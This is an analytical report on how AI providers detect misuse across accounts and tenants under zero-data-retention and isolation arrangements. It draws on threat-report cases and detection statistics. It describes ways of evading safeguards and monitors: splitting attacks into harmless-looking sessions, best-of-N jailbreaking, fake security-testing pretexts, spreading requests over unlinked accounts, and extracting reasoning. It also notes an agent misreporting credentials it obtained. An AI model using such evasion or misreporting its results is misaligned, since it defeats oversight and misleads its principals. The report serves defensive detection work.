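# Tenant isolation and the detection of misuse across customers of AI agents

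## Tenant isolation, provider access and what agents change

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. Most companies that sell agents run one shared service for many customers. Each customer organisation, with all its users and accounts, is a tenant, and tenant isolation is the set of measures that stop one tenant from reading or affecting another tenant's data and agents. Business customers increasingly also ask that the provider, the company running the model or agent service, be unable to read or keep their content. This report calls that condition provider blindness. It matters for safety because some misuse is visible only when somebody reads the records of several sessions or accounts together.

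An agent service might have a bank, a law firm and a group of intruders among its customers. The bank's agent checks loan files, and the law firm's agent searches a client's documents before a trial. The intruders have signed up twice, under the names of two small software companies. They use one account to have an agent build a copy of a bank's login page, and the other to have an agent write polite emails asking staff to log in again.

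The bank can see only its own files and its own agent's work. The same is true of the law firm and of each of the intruders' two accounts. Only the provider could compare the login page with the emails, and whether it can do so in practice depends on the terms of the service. If it keeps everyone's prompts and outputs for a month, an investigator has that long to compare the two accounts. If it deletes them as soon as it has answered, its software can examine each request only once. If its staff cannot read content at all, they may have only the request times, network addresses and payment cards to work with.

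### Walls, retention and access

People use the word "isolation" for all of these arrangements, although they conceal different things from different parties.

The most common arrangement is to isolate tenants from one another. *Enforcing tenant isolation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how this works for agents. The agent checks which tenant a request came from. A server then obtains credentials for that tenant, which let the agent open only that tenant's knowledge store and tools. Providers can also give each tenant separate memory and a separate sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent runs code.

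Isolation between customers can fail in places they never see. Serving software often caches the model's half-processed version of a prompt to save work. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested consumer software for running language models and found that one logged-in client could restore another client's cached state in all 200 trials. A client could also learn something from timing alone, because the model begins its answer sooner when the opening of a prompt is already in the cache. For all four models tested, this difference separated cached from uncached prompts almost perfectly, even over a real internet connection. The large commercial services run different software, so the result does not transfer to them directly, but it illustrates the risk that concerns a bank when it asks who else is on the machine.

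Even when customers are soundly isolated from one another, the provider can still see all their activity. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes customers' interactions with the model as logically isolated, and also describes how the service and Microsoft's staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of abuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on all use of its API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model. Those logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. In the imagined service, isolation therefore keeps the intruders out of the bank's files without preventing the provider from catching them.

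Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what the provider keeps. Under *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after it has returned the answer. OpenAI promises much the same. The provider's computers must still read a prompt to answer it, and they can run safety checks while they do, but the provider cannot review the exchange later. OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually, and Pogorelec reported the same of Anthropic's older arrangement in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

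Zero data retention (ZDR) also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with a ZDR agreement. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for specific customers, with written notice. Providers therefore still have some data for detecting misuse under ZDR, but mostly about requests that looked bad on their own.

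ZDR is also only a promise about what the provider will do. The provider still receives the content in readable form, and a customer can't easily check what happens to it next. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, described how the security company Dragos sent out nearly two million bait prompts and caught three breached AI providers; someone tried the stolen cloud keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts, and so has an interest in warning about this risk, but a ZDR contract does not stop attackers from breaching a provider.

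That worry leads to limits on what the provider can read. One tool is the customer-managed key, an encryption key that the customer controls and can withdraw. In Anthropic's version, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt stored chats, projects and files, with a log entry for every operation. Such a key lets the customer see each use and end it, but does not by itself stop the provider from reading the data, since the provider's systems use the key to unlock the data whenever they need to. Confidential computing goes further by processing data inside hardware designed to keep the machine's own operator from reading it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argued that such hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the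 difficulties.

ZDR can prevent a provider from reviewing past activity, and limits on reading customer content can prevent its staff from seeing current activity too. How much its automated systems can still see depends on their design, which matters a good deal for detecting misuse.

### Several sessions, or several customers

Cross-session detection means assessing several sessions of one account or tenant as a whole. Cross-customer detection means assessing the activity of different tenants together, to find misuse that isn't visible in any one tenant's activity. If the intruders had used a single account for the login page on Monday and the emails on Thursday, cross-session detection could have caught them. But they used two accounts under different company names, so one account's activity looked like ordinary web design and the other's like ordinary copywriting.

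The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) collects what a user has obtained from agents over many sessions and raises a flag once the pieces add up to most of, for instance, a phishing kit. It pools sessions by user ID. *Magnet* assumes that an attacker does not spread the work over several accounts. It leaves ways of linking accounts, such as by network address, to future work.

Companies' announcements are often vaguer. OpenAI said it built its new system, Private Safety Processing, partly because attackers "coordinate across accounts". It described the system as finding patterns "across related interactions" but did not explain what makes two interactions related. Anthropic, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, argued that a provider must store data so that it "can be correlated across time and accounts", and offered a design in which each customer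 holds its data in its own cloud storage. A large bank may have thousands of accounts, so a detector that reads only the bank's storage can work across accounts, but this is still cross-session detection because it reads no other tenant's data. Neither announcement describes how a detector would join records from two customers' separate stores, which the imagined phishing case requires.

Anthropic's earlier *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between analysis within one account and analysis across accounts. It describes a technique in which software condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for concerns about an account. It also describes threat-intelligence work that looks beyond individual accounts, for example by comparing unusual bursts of activity with typical use and by checking internal records against outside reports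 of attacks. Summarising one account's traffic does not require other customers' data, but the threat-intelligence work does.

### What a detector produces

Most detection starts with a classifier, an automated model that scores content or behaviour for signs of misuse. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, each instructed or trained to spot a particular kind of violation during a conversation. When a classifier flags something, the provider may send a reviewer the full exchange or only a safety signal, a limited output without the underlying content. In Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, and the customer receives the details.

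A provider that doesn't look at content still has metadata, such as the time and volume of requests, the network address and the method of payment. OpenAI classes account data, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. Investigators can learn something from records of behaviour alone. According to a conference summary of Rittinghouse and Huang's talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), a team at the software company Salesforce watched what customers' agents did, without reading any prompts, and reduced 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, which an analyst could review in a day. The summary's figures don't show how many of the alerts identified real misuse, or how much abuse raised no alert.

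Those two unknowns matter because misuse is rare. A false positive is an alarm about innocent activity, and the base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which belong to intruders, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the bad sessions while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It will flag 99 intruder sessions and about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. The false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one innocent session in 10,000, for an alarm to have an even chance of being right.

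Somebody usually has to review the flagged sessions, and the provider's inability to see them matters most at this step. Anthropic wrote that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives; under its new design, that reviewer works for the customer. A bank's security team has every reason to review flags well, but the intruders would have none if they were the customer.

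A newly registered software company would probably not get ZDR, because OpenAI and Anthropic both grant it only to customers they approve. The more likely gap is an intruder inside an approved tenant, either as one of its users or with a stolen key. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies, which moves the duty to monitor to the customer, who can still see those users' activity.

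### Why customers ask for it

The law firm in the example has a professional duty to keep its client's secrets, and the bank holds information that could move markets. Neither can let a provider's reviewer browse its transcripts. When Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on its safeguards, many said that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and that their own staff already have the training and clearance. Customers also objected that each additional company storing sensitive data means notices to their own customers, revised contracts and another set of audits.

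Such rules sometimes allow a provider to keep data. Anthropic, for example, offers customers that handle patient records under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, an arrangement in which it may retain data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. A hospital may therefore accept secure storage where a law firm wants none, and people who discuss "regulated industries" as one group miss this difference.

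Protecting trade secrets is a separate motive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report that large technology companies had limited their use of advanced models for fear of exposing intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that more companies were looking to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. This option gives customers bargaining power. It also somewhat weakens the safety case for strict retention, because no provider can see the traffic of a company that moves to its own hardware.

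Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. It had conceded in a risk report that the move would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. By August, OpenAI was telling businesses that it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without retaining customer data, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

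### What agents change

An agent acts on its own output, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that an agent with excessive privileges, such as permission to write to a database, becomes a "high-speed conduit for harm". An agent can also cause harm when the customer is not malicious. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. A monitor can recognise this only if it has access to both the user's instruction and the system's later actions.

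One assignment to an agent can turn into hundreds of requests, and the evidence of misuse may be in their order. A user may send repeated variants of a request the model has already refused, or move abruptly from harmless questions to running code. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards, though each version on its own looks like a single odd request.

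Under ZDR, a detector can still see much of a session by checking a single request. The model keeps no record of the conversation, so the customer's software normally resends the earlier turns with each new request. The check doesn't cover other sessions, however, and an attacker can start a new one at any time.

Agents also need to store their work. Anthropic's hosted agent service stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them, which makes it ineligible for ZDR. OpenAI's agent service also stores its working data until deletion and is ineligible for ZDR. A provider therefore keeps more records on a customer that uses its hosted agent than on one that calls only the model. Customers with the strictest secrecy rules have reason to run the agent's memory and tools on their own machines. The provider then receives a series of requests but no record of the task that connects them.

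Finally, agents carry passwords and access keys because they can do little without them. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. The customer's own key to the AI service is also a target. Anthropic reported misuse through stolen enterprise credentials and called it difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An intruder using the bank's key works inside the bank's isolated environment, under its ZDR agreement, and looks to the provider like the bank.

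The question is therefore which misuse each kind of isolation hides, and how much privacy loss, expense and false accusation detecting it would cause.

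## Misuse campaigns spread over many accounts

Providers publish threat reports on misuse they found and stopped, which are the best public evidence of how attackers spread their work across accounts. The longest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers about 40 cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including break-ins, propaganda and weapons software. One campaign used more than 5,000 accounts, but Anthropic mentions only one account in at least a dozen others.

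For isolation, how much an investigator had to see matters more than the number of accounts, because someone can run dozens of accounts and reveal the same thing in each. A reviewer could have recognised the harm in one conversation, needed one account's history, or had to compare several accounts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sorts its cases this way, so the sorting has to rest on what they disclosed about each case.

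### Harm that one conversation revealed

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations and steal their data. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have hit 17 or more victims in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent studied the stolen financial records to decide how much each victim could pay, then wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

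The criminal had told the agent that the work was authorised security testing, but anyone who read one of the ransom notes would have known this was false. Even so, Anthropic's investigators found the operation after the thefts, through ad hoc hunting. They found a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases the same way, after it had lasted nine months. Obvious misuse can evidently continue for a long time if nobody reads the content. Anthropic did not disclose the number of accounts or requests in either case.

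A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. The operator used a program to request invented news in fixed batches, to be turned into livestreams for rural supporters of a party that had lost power. The scheme produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic could probably have recognised the scheme from any one of the accounts, but linking them let it remove all 29. By then the videos had appeared on several channels, though Anthropic saw no sign that they had reached a wider audience.

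OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that ran a romance scam on Indonesian men, likely defrauding hundreds a month. One user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. The scammers also had the model write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, meaning the sum they hoped to extract at the end.

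### Harm that took an account's history to see

The best-known espionage case is hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

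Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, though it never said how many there were. Some intrusions had already succeeded. At its peak the campaign made several requests a second, far faster than a person could. A detector would have had little chance of picking up that pace without a record of earlier requests, but it would not have needed data from any other customer.

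Several cases in the September 2026 report follow the same pattern. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. The hackers mentioned earlier, whose agents kept stolen credentials, targeted roughly 50 organisations. They also saved their target lists and instructions so that each session could resume where the last one had stopped.

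An account's history can reveal that ordinary-looking requests are part of a misuse campaign. A Russian buyer of restricted goods asked Claude for supplier searches, tender documents and emails requesting prices, all of which Anthropic called "individually mundane". The same account also contained briefings to the buyer's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

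Using more accounts doesn't necessarily mean more misuse. A team in Russia that was building software for attack drones had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance programming, so a reviewer comparing all nine would have read a lot of innocent code. One person can also do a great deal of damage with a single account. A consultant with one subscription built most of a phone-interception system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but left it in place.

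OpenAI found perhaps the most revealing single account, which belonged to someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports described an effort to silence critics that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. Most of the operation apparently ran without OpenAI's models, so comparing ChatGPT accounts would have missed most of it.

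OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, also described one user's history when she explained to reporters why the company needed to look beyond single exchanges. Axios quoted her example, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

### Harm that only a comparison revealed

The clearest examples of misuse spread over many accounts are attempts to copy a model. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it covertly with Claude. Anthropic also doesn't sell access in China, so the Chinese companies it accuses went through resellers with large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

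Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) named three such companies, and the September report described campaigns by seven. The figures below are Anthropic's, and the account numbers often cover a shorter period than the exchange totals. The September report gives no comparable figures for two of the seven, SenseTime and MiniMax.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
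|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | more than 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
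| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12 million | not disclosed |

Xiaomi's accounts sent an average of about 13 requests a day each, which is light use for a programmer. Alibaba's averaged about 850 each on the busiest day, but an agent can make hundreds of requests on one assignment. These averages are calculated from totals, and a few accounts may have been much busier than the rest. Anthropic hasn't published how the requests were distributed across accounts.

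The prompts could look just as ordinary. In February Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers write similar prompts, but it is suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through network addresses and other request metadata, and in DeepSeek's case it also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

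Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. By Anthropic's account, the harvested material had already gone into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Just Security reported that OpenAI had told a US House committee about similar harvesting by DeepSeek.

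Some of this copying, however, was detectable without comparing accounts. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests to make Claude write out its private reasoning, and even one such request is recognisable as attempted extraction. Zhipu fed captured reasoning back to Claude to have it cleaned up for training. Anthropic had built classifiers for such requests by February. In these cases, comparing accounts mostly showed how large the campaign was and who was behind it.

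For at least ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. The requests were spread over 5,380 accounts, which comes to five or six per account per day. No reviewer could have recognised the relaying from a single account's questions, because the customers did not know Claude was involved and most of their questions were presumably honest. DeepSeek relayed some of its customers' requests too. Both companies also extracted reasoning from Claude, which a classifier might catch, but the relaying itself left nothing incriminating in the text.

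A Chinese app studio's dating service comes close to this. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people across a network of over 20 apps and sent about 2.4 million messages. The apps advertised these personas as real people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic wrote that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Comparing the accounts would have revealed the scale of the business, but a reviewer would also have needed to see the advertisements to know it was a fraud.

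In one borderline case, an Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, Anthropic's term for the units in which it groups accounts. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but did worse when the developer split the work into harmless-looking web-design tasks and continued in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic didn't disclose whether any single account contained enough of the work to reveal the malware project.

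### Clues from outside the provider

Investigators often started with evidence they could not have found by comparing their own customers. A group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation tipped off Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which was by then supplying material for a daily radio broadcast. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to a Kenyan account that wrote political posts in batches of exactly 50. In another case, some of a network's roughly 70 fake news sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic eventually traced all the sites to one Claude account.

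OpenAI relied on public posts in much the same way. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One posed as Americans angry about data centres and electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI tied the tariff group to a wider network on X by watching which accounts reposted one another. The wider network's posts about OpenAI didn't appear to contain text from OpenAI's models, so they would have left no trace in its logs. Most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no response.

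OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank. In October, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Latin American employees of a Russian-run research centre apparently did not know whom they worked for. They did much of the centre's published research themselves, in good faith, and little of it seems to have been AI-generated.

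A provider can sometimes identify malicious accounts from outside information alone, without reading their content. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts from network addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to it. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts before the group had typed a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. A separate group of North Koreans, who held remote programming jobs under false names, was much harder to spot because they mostly asked for help with ordinary website code. Anthropic found them through public reporting and information from other companies. Even a provider that can read all content may need outside information to tell which ordinary-looking accounts belong to a sanctioned state.

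### Attackers inside an honest tenant

In three of the 2026 hacking cases, the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. They ran their attacks at those customers' expense. Like the imagined intruder with the bank's key, they appeared to the provider to be the customers themselves.

One case involved people linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. After breaching one software company, they extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

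A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. It targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

The third attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys and immediately switched from their own keys to the stolen ones. A follow-on campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

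These cases are a weaker argument for comparing tenants than they seem. The attacks consisted of scanning, break-ins and data theft, so a reviewer, who could work for the customer, would have had a good chance of spotting them from the compromised customer's recent traffic alone. But the customer can't follow the attacker to the next key. If the political hacker used keys from several owners, each owner would have seen only part of the activity, and only Anthropic could have put the parts together. Anthropic didn't disclose what exposed the stolen keys, or whether any of them belonged to a customer with ZDR.

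In another case, ZDR did conceal something. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways relevant to how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute.

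Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a ZDR service that hid its users' prompts. But its developers had also used Claude through accounts outside that service, so Anthropic could describe their work in some detail. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with ZDR.

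The classifier detected a worrying request as it arrived, without needing any stored records. ZDR hid everything around that request, including what the platform's other users were doing. Anthropic was careful not to accuse the scientists of intending harm. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines, and a reviewer often can't distinguish harmful work from beneficial work without knowing who is asking and what else they have asked.

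### How many cases needed the wider view

Anthropic's two reports from 2026 describe about 45 cases. Going by those descriptions, four clearly required a comparison of accounts: MiniMax's copying campaign, the relays run by Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the dating apps. Xiaomi's copying, Moonshot's earlier campaign and the Iranian malware may have required one too. The stolen keys are a separate group, because one tenant's records could reveal the attack but not its full extent. A stricter reading might move two or three cases, but it would be hard to get the total above a quarter of the cases.

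Each of the four clear cases involved a large volume of similar activity spread over many accounts. None resembles the intrusion imagined earlier, in which the attackers built a login page in one account and wrote the emails in another. As far as the reports reveal, attackers who split a job into innocent-looking pieces did so by opening new sessions. New sessions may have worked well enough that few attackers bother with a separate identity for each piece. It is also possible that some do use separate identities and nobody has noticed, which should worry a provider. The published cases can't settle which explanation is right.

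A flood of similar requests from linked accounts often shows up in metadata, which a provider can keep under ZDR. But a person or software would probably have to examine the content of both a login page and an email to recognize that they belong to the same campaign.

### What the threat reports leave out

These cases don't establish how often attackers spread their work over many accounts. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". More importantly, a provider can only publish what it caught, and a campaign that looks innocent in every account is harder to catch than a ransom note. Four in 45 is therefore probably an underestimate, but nobody has counted the missed cases, so the size of the error is unknown.

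The evidence also comes mostly from accounts whose records the provider could inspect. OpenAI's cases mainly involve ChatGPT accounts, and Axios noted that the company's ZDR controls don't cover the free and individual paid plans. The reports therefore reveal little about misuse by business customers whose records OpenAI doesn't keep. None of them compares how often investigators find misuse among customers with and without ZDR, which would be the most direct evidence in the dispute.

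Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but all the misuse in the September report, apart from one copying case, took place on weaker models. Anthropic credits strong safeguards, and there is some evidence for this, since Zhipu's staff gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and turned to models they thought were less well protected. But we would also expect this pattern if misuse of Fable and Mythos were harder to find.

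In most cases Anthropic wrote only that it had found the activity through internal investigations or detections. A reader can't tell whether the investigators began with a classifier's alert or a payment record, or how old the records were when the investigators used them. Those details would help a great deal in judging how much a given privacy promise reduces detection.

Both companies have a stake in how people read these reports. Anthropic called its retention rule a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", so it benefits if customers and governments conclude that retention is necessary. Its September report draws roughly that conclusion for advanced biology. Anthropic has a more direct interest in the copying campaigns, because the accused companies are its competitors and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI is selling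 a system based on the same premise, that some risks appear only across several interactions, but it makes the opposite promise about who keeps the data.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of the record, even though it comes from interested parties. The FBI publicly warned about a fake law firm scam that OpenAI also described, and Microsoft reported on hotel Wi-Fi attacks by a Russian group that Anthropic had caught using Claude. Anthropic also published findings that reflect badly on it, such as a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

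The reported figures are less reliable than the cases themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that its main evidence of the scams' success was what the scammers typed, which it couldn't verify. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained credentials that didn't work, so even the attackers' own records overstated what they had achieved. Adding up the account totals across campaigns would also count some accounts more than once, because some in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which were served by the same resellers.

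## What is lost when each account is judged alone

The published cases can't show how much misuse a provider misses by judging accounts one at a time. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea, and since 2025 researchers have been testing detectors that use information from earlier requests.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a classifier flags 3 per cent of the requests in a campaign and 1 per cent of innocent requests. One flag is weak evidence of misuse, because honest customers far outnumber attackers. But if a campaign makes 200 requests through one account, the provider can expect about six flags, compared with about two from an innocent account that makes as many requests.

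Suppose the attacker spreads those 200 requests over 20 accounts, ten to each. Each account produces 0.3 flags on average, against 0.1 for an innocent account with ten requests. The ratio is still three to one, but the accounts are hard to tell apart because about 74 per cent of the attacker's never trigger a flag, and neither do 90 per cent of the innocent ones. The provider has lost only the knowledge that the requests belong together. If it can link the 20 accounts, it can again compare six expected flags with two, using the same classifier on the same requests.

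### Rare campaigns and false alarms

Six and two are averages, and some innocent groups will get six flags by bad luck. The Poisson distribution describes how often this happens. If the average number of flags is λ, the probability of getting exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose there are 100 campaigns among a million innocent groups of accounts, and each group makes 200 requests from 20 accounts. The provider has to choose how many flags raise an alarm.

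| What the provider counts | Flags needed for an alarm | Campaigns caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags across 20 linked accounts | 6 | 55 | 16,600 groups |
| Flags across 20 linked accounts | 8 | 26 | 1,100 groups |
| Flags across 20 linked accounts | 10 | 8 | 46 groups |
| Flags in each account alone | 2 | 53 | 93,600 accounts |
| Flags in each account alone | 3 | 7 | 3,100 accounts |

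When each account is judged alone, a campaign counts as caught if any one of its 20 accounts triggers an alarm. This is a generous standard because the other 19 may carry on.

To catch about half the campaigns, the provider has to accept 16,600 false alarms if it can link accounts and 93,600 if it can't. At the strictest thresholds in the table, there are 46 false alarms with linking and 3,100 without it.

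The linked results are still poor. With an alarm at six flags, only about one alarm in 300 is real. At ten flags, about 15 per cent are real, but the provider misses 92 of the 100 campaigns. No threshold avoids both false alarms and missed campaigns, because the signal is too weak to detect such rare campaigns reliably.

A more accurate classifier would solve this problem. If it flagged 10 per cent of campaign requests and still only 1 per cent of innocent ones, an alarm set at ten linked flags would catch nearly all 100 campaigns, with the same 46 false alarms.

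A second look at the content would also help. The provider could flag any group with at least six flags and have a more careful model, or a person, read everything in it. If this review missed one campaign in ten and wrongly confirmed one innocent group in 1,000, it would confirm about 50 campaigns and 17 innocent groups.

Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with ZDR, so it could still count flags over time. But the second look requires the text of the group's other 194 requests, which Anthropic does not keep under ZDR.

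### The general rule

Counting flags wastes some information, because most classifiers produce a score and not just a yes or no. The standard way to use the whole score is a likelihood ratio. For each request, the provider divides the probability of seeing that score in a campaign, p₁, by the probability of seeing it in innocent use, p₀. If the requests are independent, it can add up the logarithms:

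evidence = Σ ln [ p₁(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the score of request i. In the example, a flag adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the total, and a request without a flag subtracts about 0.02. A campaign's requests therefore add about 0.013 each on average, or about 2.6 over 200 requests. With 10,000 innocent groups for every campaign, the total has to reach ln 10,000, or about 9.2, before a group is as likely to be a campaign as not. On average that takes about 700 linked requests.

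More generally, if a campaign makes N requests that carry an average of D units of evidence each, the total is N × D. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over K accounts that the provider can't link, each account holds only N × D / K. With 20 accounts, the 2.6 units in the example become 0.13 per account.

A provider can also keep a running total and act as soon as it passes a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which Sadhuka and colleagues developed in 2025 to tell successful agent runs from unsuccessful ones. The test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio passes 1/α, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a given run to at most α. In practice, users have to estimate the ratio from past data, which weakens the guarantee somewhat.

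*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses the matching formula for detection time, about ln(1/α) / D observations on average. An attacker who behaves more like an ordinary customer makes D smaller, so the provider has to watch for longer. If D is above zero, the provider will eventually detect an attack that continues long enough, but the campaign in the example finishes after 200 requests and the provider needs 700. If the provider can't link the accounts, it also has to start again from zero with each new one.

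### When flags are not independent

All of this assumes that one flag doesn't make another more likely, which isn't true of real customers. A company that tests its clients' security will repeatedly trigger a hacking classifier in the course of legitimate work. Suppose one innocent group in 1,000 does such work, and the classifier flags 10 per cent of its requests. The average rate of false flags hardly changes, but an alarm at ten linked flags now picks up more than 1,000 innocent groups instead of 46, and nearly all the new ones are security testers.

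Repetition causes a similar problem. If a user sends a refused request ten times with small changes, the ten flags are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and adding them up overstates the evidence against the user.

The remedy is to measure how surprising each score is given the ones before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this for streams of model use, and warns that the streams also drift as users, models and refusal policies change. The provider therefore needs to know in some detail how innocent customers behave over time, which it can learn only from records of their activity.

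Khilar set alarm thresholds using early weeks of real chat traffic. The alarms should have gone off in 1 per cent of later innocent weeks, but they went off in 12 per cent. Shuffling individual accounts to simulate innocent traffic also failed, because it removed similarities between ordinary users, such as students with the same homework deadline sending the same problems. Khilar got reliable thresholds only by comparing each week with whole past weeks.

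Dependence can also work in the provider's favour. In the earlier phishing example, many honest customers ask for a login page and many ask for an email about passwords, so neither request adds much to the sum. The attackers stand out because one customer asks for both, for the same bank. A sum of separate scores misses that combination, so a detector has to look at the two requests together.

### Detectors that remember one user

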